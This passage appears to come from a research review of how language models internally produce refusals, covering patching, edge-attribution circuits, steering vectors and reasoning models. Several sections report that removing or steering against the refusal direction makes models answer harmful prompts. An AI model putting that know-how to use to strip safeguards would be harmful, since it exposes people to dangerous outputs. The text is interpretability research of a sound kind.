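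The team chose the attention layers by how well a probe on their outputs separated harmful from harmless prompts. For the MLPs, they looked at later layers and took the first sustained run that favoured refusal words more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. These are not necessarily the layers that write refusal words most strongly. In Llama-3.1-8B they were layers 14 to 18 of 32, well before the end.

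The main experiment used 100 pairs of prompts and seven configurations. When outputs from harmful prompts were swapped into harmless runs, restoring the MLPs blocked 64% of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, 65% in Qwen3-8B and 82% in Gemma4-12B, all without reasoning. When outputs from harmless prompts were swapped into harmful runs, restoring the MLPs blocked 69% in Qwen3-8B and 87% in Gemma4-12B. Llama's total effect in that direction was too small to distinguish from zero, so a percentage would mean little.

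Restoring any later block might pull the score back towards normal, so the team also compared MLPs with attention. They used half of the pairs to choose the later layers, then tested on the other half by restoring either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs in those layers. Restoring the MLP outputs removed 26.5% of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, 79.4% in Qwen3-8B and 82.8% in Gemma4-12B. Restoring the attention outputs removed 19.2% of the effect in Gemma4-12B, but increased it by 15.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and 34.6% in Qwen3-8B.

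The negative values mean that restoring attention made the effect of the original swap larger. Later attention in Llama and Qwen may normally counteract the change caused by the swap, and holding attention at its original output would prevent that. This would resemble the late attention in Sarvam-30B that suppresses refusal, except that in Llama and Qwen it would counteract changes in either direction.

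Of the swaps covered here, this comparison is the best evidence that late MLPs do something late attention does not, because it matches the depth and number of blocks and does not rely on adding up contributions to a logit. The low figure for Llama also shows how much the result depends on the choice of layers. With half the prompts, the selection rule picked layers 22 and 23 instead of 14 to 18, and the blocked share fell from 64% in the main experiment to 26.5%, though the swapped attention layers also changed.

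### What the models wrote

A swap can change the refusal score without making the model refuse. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a swap that only damages the model can look like a real effect on a logit difference, because damage tends to lower the score of whichever word scored higher before. On a harmless prompt, this would weaken compliance words and look like a shift towards refusal. Weng and colleagues therefore also let the models write full replies. The table shows how many of 100 harmless prompts each model refused, as judged by a language model.

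| Configuration | No intervention | Attention swapped | Attention swapped, MLPs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma4-12B, reasoning | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | 23 | 21 | 24 |

In the first three rows, the swap produced real refusals and restoration removed most of them. In Qwen3-8B, restoration removed 25 of the 28 additional refusals (89%), although it blocked only 65% of the effect on the score. A threshold would explain the difference, since the remaining effect was usually too small to change the reply.

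The opposite swap changed fewer replies. In Gemma4-12B, the number of harmful prompts answered rose from 4 to 22, and restoration brought it back to 5. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose only from 8 to 10. Harmful prompts may start further from the threshold. The swap also affects only one position, so later attention can still bring in information about the harmful request from the rest of the prompt.

### Where the pathway is less clear

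In Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning, restoring the MLPs blocked only 19% of the attention swap's effect on the score in one direction and 11% in the other, so most of that effect evidently did not pass through the MLPs. The swap had not increased this model's refusals, which left little change in behaviour to explain.

The choice of MLP layers also mattered less than one would expect if the effect ran through a single pathway. As a control, Weng and colleagues restored a random set of MLP layers instead, drawing one set for each of three models from all the layers after the swapped attention. The table shows the results for swaps from harmful into harmless runs.

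| Model | Chosen MLP layers | Effect blocked | Random later MLP layers | Effect blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14–18 | 64.4% | 14, 15, 17, 22, 25 | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21–23 | 65.4% | 32, 33, 35 | 30.4% |
| Gemma4-12B | 32–35 | 82.3% | 29, 32, 40, 45 | 73.5% |

The chosen layers did better every time, but the random ones also blocked a lot. In the opposite direction in Gemma4-12B, the two sets were almost equal, at 86.6% and 84.4%. Overlap explains some of this, since three of Llama's five random layers were also in the chosen set. With only one random draw per model, it is hard to say how a typical random set would perform.

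Qwen3-8B gives the most useful comparison because its two sets of layers do not overlap. The randomly drawn layers were 32, 33 and 35, near the end of the 36-layer network, where MLPs tend to make their largest direct contribution to refusal words. Yet restoring the MLPs in those layers blocked less than half as much as restoring those in layers 21 to 23. The earlier MLPs probably matter largely through what they pass on to later blocks. If so, turning the signal into words takes several steps, ending with the block that raises "I".

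Reasoning models fit the account least well. When the team swapped outputs after the chain of thought, just before the answer, the number of harmless prompts these models refused changed by at most two. Single-layer swaps had moved their refusal scores much as they had in other models, so the score at the answer boundary can change even when the reply does not. Later tokens can still attend to the reasoning written before the swap, which may keep a change at one position from altering the reply.

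Late attention could also have a larger role at the end of a chain of thought. Yin and colleagues point out that the tokens closing a chain of thought are the same for every prompt, so information about the request can reach them only through attention. This reasoning led them to find attention heads, mostly in late layers, that suppress refusal in poorly aligned reasoning models.

Some late heads also affect refusal when no reasoning is involved. Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the answer-letter heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which are in roughly the last quarter of the network, and a refusal token became slightly more likely. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers left the token's probability close to its original value. Late attention can therefore affect refusal when a prompt gives it a competing answer to promote. Matched pairs of open-ended requests would not reveal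 this effect.

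## The path an added refusal vector takes to the output

Swapping a block's output changes everything the block passes on, so researchers have to trace individual connections to find out which later blocks use that output. Steering suits this well. If a model runs twice on the same text and a researcher adds a refusal vector at a middle layer in only one run, every later difference between the runs comes from the vector. Researchers can therefore follow its effect from block to block until it reaches the output words.

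### Scoring every connection

Each connection is an edge from the output of one component $u$ to the input of a later component $v$. Patching an edge changes what $v$ receives from $u$, while every other component still receives $u$'s old output. Measuring each edge's effect exactly takes a separate run of the network, and even a small chat model has thousands of edges.

Edge attribution patching estimates all of the effects together. Let $m$ be the measured output, for example the difference between two logits, and let $u$ and $u^*$ be the component's outputs with and without the change. Patching the edge then changes $m$ by roughly

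$$(u - u^*) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where the gradient describes how $m$ responds to small changes in the input of $v$. A single backward pass through the network gives this gradient for every component.

The estimate can be badly wrong when the change is large. For example, if a neuron's activation is the amount by which its input exceeds 4, raising the input from 2 to 8 raises the activation from 0 to 4. The gradient is 0 at an input of 2, which gives an estimate of 0, and 1 at an input of 8, which gives an estimate of 6. Integrated gradients (the "IG" in EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several steps between the two endpoints. With ten evenly spaced steps, seven are above the threshold, so the average gradient is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.7 × 6 = 4.2.

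Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, adapted the method to steering. With $h^*$ for the unsteered state at the layer where the vector $s$ enters, and $\alpha$ for its strength, an edge's score is

$$(u - u^*) \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{h^* + \frac{i-0.5}{T}\alpha s}, \qquad T = 10.$$

In other words, they averaged the gradient over ten steering strengths between zero and the full dose.

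They also extended the method from single tokens to whole replies. They generated a reply with steering, then ran the steered and unsteered models on it. At each position, $m$ is the logit of the steered model's preferred next token minus the logit of the unsteered model's preferred next token. For a harmless question, the comparison might be "I" against "Sure" at the first position, then "cannot" against "would" after "I". They skipped positions where both models preferred the same token and averaged each edge's score over the rest. They repeated this for replies written without steering, on harmful and harmless prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, this gave 40,473 positions from 358 replies, more than 100 per reply, so the scores mostly describe the body of a reply rather than its first word.

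### About a tenth of the edges

A set of edges that carries a behaviour is known as a circuit. To test a circuit $C$, Cheng and colleagues added the vector but held every edge outside $C$ at its unsteered value. With $M$ for all the edges and $\varnothing$ for none, faithfulness is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

The threshold for counting a circuit as faithful was 85%. The table shows how many edges each model needed to reach that threshold for a difference-in-means vector. It counts only edges after the point where the vector is added, because the two runs are identical before then.

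| Model | Vector added at layer | Later edges | Edges needed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 15 of 26 | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 of 28 | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 20 of 36 | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

The edges outside the circuit carried almost none of the effect on their own. In Gemma and Llama, random edge sets twice the size of the circuit carried less than 10% of it.

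The researchers trained two more refusal vectors for each of the same two models. They optimized one to make a set of desired replies more likely, and the other to favour desired replies over undesired ones. The three vectors in each model pointed in rather different directions, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42, yet any two of their circuits shared roughly 90% or more of the smaller circuit's edges. Each vector also kept most of its effect when it could act only through the edges chosen for another vector.

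The later layers therefore seem to process quite different vectors in much the same way. But part of the overlap may not be specific to refusal, because any vector added at a given layer has to pass through the same later blocks, and some edges may matter for every kind of steering. A vector for an unrelated behaviour would provide a baseline, but the study covers only refusal. The vectors are also not fully independent, because some of the training replies came from steering with the difference-in-means vector.

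Using gradients to choose the coordinates, Cheng and colleagues could set about 85% of each vector's coordinates to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama and keep most of the steering effect. Causing refusals evidently takes more of the vector than preventing them. When Llama's difference-in-means vector was cut to 9 of its 3,072 coordinates, the share of harmless prompts it made the model refuse fell from 97% to 4.5%, but it still weakened refusals of harmful prompts almost as well as before.

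### What an attention head makes of the vector

The effect of the added vector on an attention head has a simple form. Let $x_j$ be the rest of the state at position $j$, $\rho_j$ the size that the normalization divides by, and $\gamma$ its learned gains. With attention weights $a_{ij}$, the head adds to position $i$

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,\frac{(x_j + \alpha s)\odot\gamma}{\rho_j}\,W_{OV} = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{a_{ij}}{\rho_j}\,(x_j\odot\gamma)\,W_{OV} \;+\; \alpha\Big(\sum_{j \le i}\frac{a_{ij}}{\rho_j}\Big)\,(s\odot\gamma)\,W_{OV}.$$

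Cheng and colleagues call the last factor, $(s\odot\gamma)W_{OV}$, the steering value vector. It depends only on the added vector and the model's weights. The prompt affects the number multiplying it, and so how much of it the head writes, but not its direction, because the same $s$ is present at every position.

Rescaling a vector doesn't change the order of its logits, so the logit lens gives one fixed ranking of tokens per head. The table shows some of the top 20 tokens for several heads and for the vectors themselves (L16H1 is head 1 of layer 16).

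| Model and vector | Source | Among the top 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trained on desired replies | Vector itself | "disambiguazione", "httphttps", "Lähteet" |
| | L16H1 | "prohibition", "forbidding", "safety" |
| | L22H1 | "integrity", "honesty", "subversive" |
| | L23H0 | "wouldn", "don", "isn" |
| Llama, difference-in-means | Vector itself | "istan", "nowhere", "slang" |
| | L15H15 | "forbidden", "prohibited", "cannot" |
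| Qwen, difference-in-means | Vector itself | "illegal", "unethical", "prohibited" |
| | L22H4 | "forbidden", "illegal", "unsafe" |

In Gemma and Llama, vectors that decode to almost nothing sensible decode to recognizable words after one pass through a head's OV matrix. This is direct evidence of the kind of step the logit lens misses when applied to the refusal direction alone. The full token lists for L16H1 and L23H0 are convincing. Most of L16H1's 20 tokens concern prohibition or prevention, and L23H0's include negations in German, Dutch and Portuguese. Other heads are less convincing, such as L17H7, where "never" and "malignant" appear among unrelated fragments. Passing random vectors through the same heads would show how much the words depend on the refusal vector and how much on the head.

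Most of these words are about harm and prohibition. Refusals don't open with them, so something still has to turn "forbidden" into "I cannot". L23H0 is an exception, because "wouldn" and "don" begin "wouldn't" and "don't", which might well follow "I" in a refusal.

Head L17H6 in Gemma works against the vector by removing harm-related content from the stream, whereas other heads add such content. Its importance score is strongly negative, and its top tokens make no sense, but reversing the sign of its output yields words about harm. Two of the Qwen heads that Cheng and colleagues list, in layers 20 and 22, also yield words like "forbidden" only with the sign reversed. The researchers suspect superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A vector that represents refusal well for some heads might then represent its opposite for others.

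### Freezing attention scores and values

To measure how much each route matters, the researchers ran the model without steering at every step, saved its attention weights, and substituted them into the steered run. This freezes the QK circuits, so the vector cannot change where any head attends. They froze the OV values in the same way. One narrower test removed the vector's direct contribution from the value inputs of all heads, and another removed it from the inputs of all MLPs.

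The table gives the loss of steering effect in percentage points, first for harmless prompts and then for harmful ones. For example, freezing the OV values in Gemma lowered the share of harmless prompts it refused from 100% to 43%, a loss of 57 points.

| Route removed | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores (QK) | 3, 6 | 11, 15 | 5, 13 | 8.83 |
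| Attention values (OV) | 57, 74 | 96, 60 | 47, 50 | 64.00 |
| Steering value vectors only | 35, 60 | 86, 38 | 17, 46 | 47.00 |
| Direct MLP input only | 29, 23 | 50, 76 | 60, 33 | 45.17 |

The effect of steering passes mainly through what heads copy and what MLPs compute, and least through attention scores. The edge scores are consistent with this. For the difference-in-means vector, at most 7.5% of the highest-scoring edges in any model end at queries or keys, although 69 to 81% of all candidate edges do.

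It would be a mistake to conclude that the model ignores attention scores when it refuses on its own. Steering places the same vector at every position, which makes it almost irrelevant where a head looks. If the sizes $\rho_j$ were all equal, the factor in front of the steering value vector would be $\alpha/\rho$ for any attention pattern, because the weights add up to 1. The vector also has limited influence on the pattern itself. Leaving out normalization, a head scores position $j$ by

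$$(x_i + \alpha s)\,W_{QK}\,(x_j + \alpha s)^{\top},$$

and the terms with $s$ on the right add the same amount for every $j$, which the softmax cancels. Only $\alpha s\,W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top}$ can redirect attention. (Normalization and the models' encoding of position make the cancellation inexact.) In an ordinary run, the refusal signal is stronger at some positions than at others, so the choice of position could matter a great deal. Tan's eight middle-layer heads in Gemma 2B IT, for instance, attended to the one word that made a request harmful.

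The two narrower tests give the fairest comparison between attention and MLPs, since each removes only the vector's direct contribution. Their averages differ by less than two points, and neither attention nor the MLPs are consistently more important. In Llama, removing the steering value vectors caused a larger loss on harmless prompts, while removing the direct MLP input caused a larger loss on harmful ones. The 64-point loss from freezing the OV values also includes changes that reach attention through earlier blocks. Cheng and colleagues did not freeze the MLPs in this broader way, so the full contribution of MLPs could be larger than 45 points.

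Much of the reading happens soon after the vector enters the stream. All six heads listed for Llama are in layers 12 to 15, and five of the six for Qwen are in layers 20 to 23. The vector remains in the stream, so later heads could also read it, but few are listed. This fits Arditi's observation that the model seems to read the refusal direction in a local region around the middle of the network.

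### Different directions, different refusals

Joad and colleagues found that different refusal vectors had similar effects on how often a model refuses, as one would expect if they take much the same path. The vectors differed in how they made the model word its refusals. At their highest strength, each of the 11 directions made Gemma-2-9B refuse 98 to 100% of harmful prompts and 88 to 100% of benign ones. Results varied more for Llama-3.1-8B, which refused only 65% of harmful prompts with the direction from incomplete requests, compared with 88 to 100% with the other ten.

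The refusals read very differently depending on the direction. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along each direction and asked either how to steal from an old lady or "Why did you hit me?" The direction computed from questions that treat the model as human produced "I am not a person, I don't have feelings or thoughts". The direction from incomplete requests produced confusion and a request for more context, even though nothing was missing. Directions from harmful requests led to moral judgements, and the direction from requests for professional advice added "I am not a lawyer, and I cannot provide legal advice."

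The steering value vector suggests how this could work. Because the OV matrix is linear, a head's response to the sum of two vectors is the sum of its responses to each. Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 share a component that could produce the refusal, while the rest of each direction passes through the same heads and affects the wording. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar mix of shared and differing effects in Gemma, where L16H1 gave words for "forbidden" for all three of their vectors, but L25H6 gave words about harm for only two.

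Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found that the shared part shrinks with depth in Gemma-2-9B. They listed the 1,000 features most associated with refusal for each of their 11 sets of prompts. The number of features on all 11 lists fell from 591 at layer 9 to 517 at layer 20 and 421 at layer 31. This is compatible with Son and colleagues' finding that the reason for a refusal becomes distinct later than the refusal itself.

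Removing the directions gave less uniform results than adding them. Without intervention, Gemma refused 50% of harmful prompts. Removing a direction computed from unsafe requests or from false alarms lowered that to 15% or less, but removing one of the four other directions lowered it only to between 34% and 45%. In Llama, the rate stayed between 35% and 64% whichever direction Joad and colleagues removed, and they suggest that Llama has redundant paths. So adding a direction can cause refusals even if ordinary refusals don't depend on it.

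### The added vector's route and the model's own

This raises the question of whether steering uses the same path as the model's own refusals. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu applied Cheng and colleagues' position-by-position comparison to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering away from refusal at layer 15 of 28. They found a transmission circuit, a set of edges that carries the effect of steering to the output. The circuit contains 8,000 of the 194,117 later edges (4.12%) and has a faithfulness of 87.05%.

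The result also held for full replies. The model refused 98.44% of 64 harmful prompts without steering and 3.13% with it. When only the 8,000 edges could carry the vector's effect, the model refused 9.38%. Blocking those edges and leaving the rest open returned refusals to 98.44%. A random set of 8,000 edges carried no detectable effect on its own, and blocking it left steering almost intact.

The two researchers caution that this circuit carries the effect of a particular intervention and may not be the one that produces ordinary refusals. Their work on sycophancy shows how much two such circuits can differ. A circuit of 2,998 edges carried the effect of a sycophancy vector with a faithfulness of 91.63%. When the difference between the runs came from an instruction to be sycophantic instead of a vector, even 99,979 edges reached only 76.8%. The edge counts are not strictly comparable because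 the circuits span different parts of the network, but the gap is very large.

They did not run the equivalent test for refusal. Steering away from refusal on harmful prompts is probably closer to that test than causing refusals on harmless ones, because it counteracts a signal the model produced itself. But it subtracts the same amount at every position, even where the signal was weak. A better test would add no vector and would replace the values on the transmission circuit's edges in a harmful run with those from a matched harmless run. If refusals disappeared, that would show that the model's own signal depends on those edges too.

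In a second experiment, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu added no vector. They compared ordinary runs on harmful prompts with runs in which they removed the refusal direction at every layer, and used two methods to search for a circuit from the input to the refusal logits. In the direct method, they picked the highest-scoring edges across the whole network. In the two-stage method, they first found 699 edges that supply the refusal component at layer 15, then found edges that carry the resulting state from there to the output.

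| Total edges | Faithfulness, two-stage | Faithfulness, direct |
|---|---|---|
| 2,699 | 70.49% | 54.85% |
| 8,199 | 84.45% | 73.63% |
| 8,699 | 84.87% | 74.39% |
| 10,699 | 85.61% | 71.10% |

A direct circuit, with complete paths from input to output, needed 21,605 edges to match the two-stage circuit, which has 10,699. In full replies, the model normally refused 98.44% of the prompts, but it refused only 31.25% without the refusal direction. It refused 90.63% when only the two-stage circuit's edges kept their normal values, and 51.56% when only the same number of direct edges did.

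These results suggest that layer 15 is a natural place to divide the computation. However, as in the restoration test, the refusal direction has a built-in advantage because removing it created the difference between the runs. The two-stage circuit also passes on the complete layer-15 state, not just the refusal component.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied refusal without steering the model or removing a direction. They traced what leads Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, to start refusals with the word "I". They replaced the model's MLPs with sparse, more interpretable features and graphed how the features influence each other and the output. When a prompt asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, features for that danger activated a cluster for harmful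 requests. That cluster activated one for "the assistant should refuse", which activated one for saying "I" in a refusal. The boundaries between the clusters were fuzzy.

Suppressing the harmful-request cluster made the model write a public safety warning about mixing the chemicals instead of refusing outright. Normally the refusal features inhibit the features for giving a warning, so the chain affects what kind of cautious reply the model gives as well as whether it refuses.

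This chain loosely resembles what Cheng and colleagues found with steering, where attention heads turn the vector into words about prohibition before any refusal phrase appears, though the models and units of analysis differ. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the refusal directions in earlier work represent harm in general, which fits the words that Qwen's vector decodes to ("illegal", "unethical"). The graphs from Lindsey and colleagues also hold attention patterns fixed, which sometimes hides important effects. In one reply that began by complying, suppressing the features for the start of a new sentence mostly led to a direct refusal when attention patterns were frozen, but the model kept complying when the patterns could change. Attention scores can therefore determine the outcome in an ordinary run, even though they matter little for steering.

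### Can thousands of edges be compact?

Cheng and colleagues describe refusal steering as highly localized, and Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu call their circuits compact. Tan looked for a small refusal circuit in Gemma 2B IT but considered the search a failure. The measurements conflict less than the descriptions do, because Tan counted components and the others counted edges.

In Gemma 2 2B, the layers from 15 onwards contain 88 attention heads and 11 MLPs. A circuit of 900 edges averages about nine per component, so it could leave out 90% of the edges and still include every head and MLP. For Llama 3.2 3B, the average is about 34 edges per component. A low percentage of edges is therefore compatible with Tan's finding that the work is spread over many blocks.

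Still, the effect is far from evenly spread across edges, or random circuits would do much better. The two-stage results suggest that a small share of the edges accounts for most of it, while many others each add a little. Not counting the 699 early edges, a circuit with 2,000 later edges reaches a faithfulness of 70.49%, and adding another 8,000 raises that only to 85.61%.

By this count, the part of the circuit after layer 15 is also about 14 times as large as the part before it. Turning the signal into words may involve more of the network than producing it. The comparison is uneven, though, because the early edges only have to reproduce one number per token, while the later ones have to produce the right logits.

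It is fair to call the circuit "compact" in the sense that a small share of the possible connections carries most of the effect. That does not mean a person could read the circuit and explain how the model refuses, and Tan's negative result on that question still holds. Even Lindsey and colleagues, whose graphs are shorter, grouped many features by hand, and they found several dozen consistently influential features across 200 harmful prompts.

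### Where attention matters and where MLPs do

Some of these studies emphasize attention and others MLPs, mostly because they examined different layers and measured different functions there.

In the layers before the refusal direction forms, attention contributes most, because only attention can bring information about the request to the end of the prompt. The six early heads that Arditi and Obeso found in Llama-2 belong to this stage. Weng and colleagues measured how much adding each block's output to the residual stream made harmful prompts easier to separate from harmless ones. Attention outputs helped, mostly in early layers, while MLP outputs made almost no difference or slightly reduced the separation.

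Once the direction is in the residual stream, both attention and MLPs take it as input. Cheng and colleagues concentrate on attention, but MLPs are also central by their edge scores. For the difference-in-means vector, MLPs received 50 to 56% of the highest-scoring edges in the three models, although only 2 to 7% of the candidate edges end in MLPs. Attention values received 16 to 32%. The researchers acknowledge that they did not closely examine what MLPs do with this input.

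In the network's last layers, MLPs account for most of the measured contribution to refusal words. Weng and colleagues found that attention contributed little, but their list of refusal tokens leaves out "forbidden" and "prohibited", which some attention heads decode to. A head that writes "forbidden" would add almost nothing to their measure of refusal, even if a later MLP depended on its output to produce "I" or "sorry". That dependence would also explain why restoring later MLP outputs undid so much of an attention swap.

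Another difference is that Weng and colleagues measured the position before the first visible token, whereas Cheng and colleagues averaged over the whole reply. A head such as L23H0, which promotes "don" and "wouldn", would contribute little to a reply's first word but could matter for the next few.

The role of late attention is less clear. It suppresses refusal in Sarvam-30B, as does a single late head in one version of Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma 2 2B, opposition also appears at head L17H6, just two layers after the added vector enters. None of these experiments tested whether such heads act on the output directly or by weakening the input to later MLPs. Edge scores for the heads' outgoing connections could help settle this.

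## When refusal appears during the response

A model runs its whole network again for every token it writes. The previous sections mostly covered the run that produces the first visible word, and the depth at which the refusal signal turns into "I" or "sorry" in that run. But a refusal is many tokens long, and a reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before the refusal begins. Measurements at different positions in the text show that a refusal can be determined long before the model writes it.

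### From "I" to "cannot"

Howard and colleagues found that 87 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 91 refusals of harmful JailbreakBench requests began "I'm sorry, but I". That opening is six tokens long, and the seventh token begins the clause that refuses. The last column of the table gives invented examples of helpful replies that share the text up to that point.

| Position | Token | Possible helpful reply |
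|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I" | "I can help you with that" |
| 2 | "'m" | "I'm happy to help" |
| 3 | "sorry" | "I'm sorry to hear that", followed by advice |
| 4 to 6 | ",", "but", "I" | "I'm sorry, but I need one more detail first" |
| 7 | "cannot", or the start of "can't" or "don't" | Very few |

In this phrase, "sorry" raises the likelihood of a refusal the most, and "cannot" makes the refusal explicit. In a model that prefers "I can't", the deciding token is "'t", because "I can" could still lead to "I can help". Weng and colleagues ranked the tokens in the first eight positions of replies by how strongly they were associated with refusal. For Llama-3.1-8B, "'t" came first, ahead of "I", while for Qwen3-8B the order was "I", then "cannot".

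In practice, the first token is often enough to tell a refusal from a helpful reply, because helpful replies rarely start with "I". *SDialog* (2025) averaged a model's first-token probabilities over many harmless requests. The probability was spread over many openers, and the most likely one, "Here", had an average probability of 0.26. Howard and colleagues built a check that follows a model's top-ranked tokens until they stop matching any known refusal opening. On requests that the models answered, the check needed 1.4 to 3.1 tokens on average, depending on the model.

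Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Once the model has written "I'm sorry, but I", the probability of the next token depends on those words, and a refusal is by far the most natural continuation.

Attention in layer 20 reads the state that entered layer 20 at each earlier position. A refusal signal from layer 12 of the last prompt token therefore stays available to the upper layers at every later step. But no attention block can read the output of the final layer, so the last MLP's output at one position can affect later positions only through the token the model chose, which enters the first layer like any other token. Both the signal stored at earlier positions and the text written so far therefore support a refusal in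 progress.

A side experiment by Howard and colleagues suggests that the opening words of a response can by themselves cause a refusal. They intervened within the first few tokens when Llama-3.1-8B's top-ranked token did not fit a refusal opening but the tokens that did fit had a combined probability of at least 5%. In those cases, they substituted the most likely token that fit. On JailbreakBench, the share of prompts with the expected outcome fell from 89.35% to 84.00%, although the model still gave every refusal it would normally have given. The extra errors were presumably harmless requests that the model refused because of a substituted token.

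A model sometimes starts to comply and then refuses. Across seven models, the team found 31 such cases among 8,512 refusals, typically an offer to help followed by "but I cannot". The refusal started a median of 22 tokens into the reply, and in 29 of the 31 cases it came before any of the requested content.

### What random sampling changes

A model that always picks its top-ranked token gives essentially the same reply every time. Most chat applications sample at random instead, and a temperature $T$ controls how random the choice is. With $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$,

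$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose "I" and "Sure" are the only candidates, and the logit for "I" is higher by 5. The probability of "I" is then 99.3% at a temperature of 1 and 92.4% at a temperature of 2. Temperature is applied only after the network has produced its logits, so the state at the last prompt token is the same in both cases. Sampling is therefore a useful test, because it varies the words without changing the original signal.

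Howard and colleagues found that a linear classifier could predict almost without error, from the model's state at the end of the prompt, whether the model would refuse when it always chose its top-ranked token. At a temperature of 2, the seven models still refused prompts they would normally refuse 91.9% of the time on average, with a range of 84% to 98% across models and datasets. When each prompt was sampled ten times, between 14.5% and 38.2% of these prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. The state at the end of the prompt therefore makes refusal very likely but doesn't guarantee it in every sample.

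The wording changed much more than the outcome. The table shows what Qwen2.5-7B wrote in response to harmful prompts that it refuses when decoding without sampling. The categories come from phrase matching and a panel of three classifier models.

| Reply | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a stock opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal with a softer phrase, such as "I must emphasize" | 12.9% | 19.0% | 23.1% |
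| Acknowledgement, then a decline | 3.7% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Refusal in other words | 6.5% | 9.2% | 18.5% |
| Coherent reply that does not refuse | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Unusable or unclear text | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Between temperatures 1 and 2, stock openings became 25 percentage points less common, while coherent non-refusals rose by only 2 points. Most of the samples that lost the stock phrase were still refusals. Evidently the refusal signal supports many wordings, so a model that misses its usual first words can often refuse with others. The panel may slightly overcount refusals. When three of the researchers labelled 50 replies by hand, the majority disagreed with the panel on five, all non-refusals that the panel had counted as refusals.

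The activity of the late layers also depends on the words already written, even when the prompt and its stored states are the same. On harmful JailbreakBench prompts, 43% of samples at a temperature of 2 departed from the model's usual first four tokens. A refusal-related feature from a sparse autoencoder trained on the last block was active at 56.1% of the first four positions when a sample repeated the usual opening, but at only 26.3% when it began with a different known refusal phrase. This feature probably responds in part to the stock wording itself, so the drop doesn't show that the model was less inclined to refuse.

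### Refusal words wait for the answer

In reasoning models, the reasoning comes between the prompt and the answer. Weng and colleagues studied six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They took measurements at the start of the assistant's turn, at the start of the reasoning, at points 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning, and at the answer boundary.

Linear probes could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts at all six positions. Their performance dropped inside the reasoning and recovered at the answer boundary. The researchers suggest it dropped because states inside the reasoning also have to encode its content, which dilutes the signal for harm. Inside the reasoning, probes on attention outputs did better than probes on MLP outputs, but the two did about equally well at the boundaries.

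The scores of refusal words changed differently. Net MLP writing, which measures how much more the MLPs favour refusal words on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, stayed low at all three points inside the reasoning and showed no sign of building up, then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the answer boundary. With reasoning switched off, the same models had a median of 13.94 for MLPs and −1.47 for attention.

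The jump also appeared with the other lists of refusal words the team tried in two models. For those models, the table compares the highest value at the three points inside the reasoning with the value at the answer boundary.

| Word list | Qwen3-8B, inside reasoning | Qwen3-8B, answer boundary | Qwen3-14B, inside reasoning | Qwen3-14B, answer boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 1.73 | 18.72 | 1.95 | 17.92 |
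| "I" as the only refusal token | −3.18 | 21.82 | −0.43 | 26.05 |
| Three tokens from the model's own replies | 0.59 | 21.91 | 1.26 | 21.89 |
| Eight tokens from the model's own replies | 2.32 | 12.32 | 2.45 | 14.52 |

These scores show when refusal words become likely, which may be much later than when the refusal is determined, so they can't show that it is determined at the answer boundary. All four lists contain words that start an answer. In the middle of a sentence of reasoning, neither "sorry" nor "Sure" is a likely next word, so the scores could stay low even if the refusal were already determined.

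A control experiment supports this reading. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3's chat template still adds an empty reasoning block after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the answer starts later than the turn even though the model has written nothing in between. From the start of the turn to the start of the answer, net MLP writing rose by 11.50 in Qwen3-8B and 18.18 in Qwen3-14B on the original word list, compared with 13.56 and 17.84 with reasoning switched on. It also rose with every other word list, by at least 2.58.

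So the jump doesn't require the model to write any reasoning. The empty block is identical for every prompt, so its text adds no information about whether the request is harmful. The jump most likely happens because the next token is now the first word of the answer.

The beginning of the reasoning looks like the reverse case. In *First Token Matters*, Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens at this point to harmful prompts that the model eventually refused and to others that it answered. In both groups, the late layers favoured "Okay" and "Alright" and suppressed "I" and "Sorry". The researchers interpret this as the late layers overriding the model's safety representations. A simpler explanation is that the late layers promote the likely next word, and these models almost always begin a chain of thought with "Okay".

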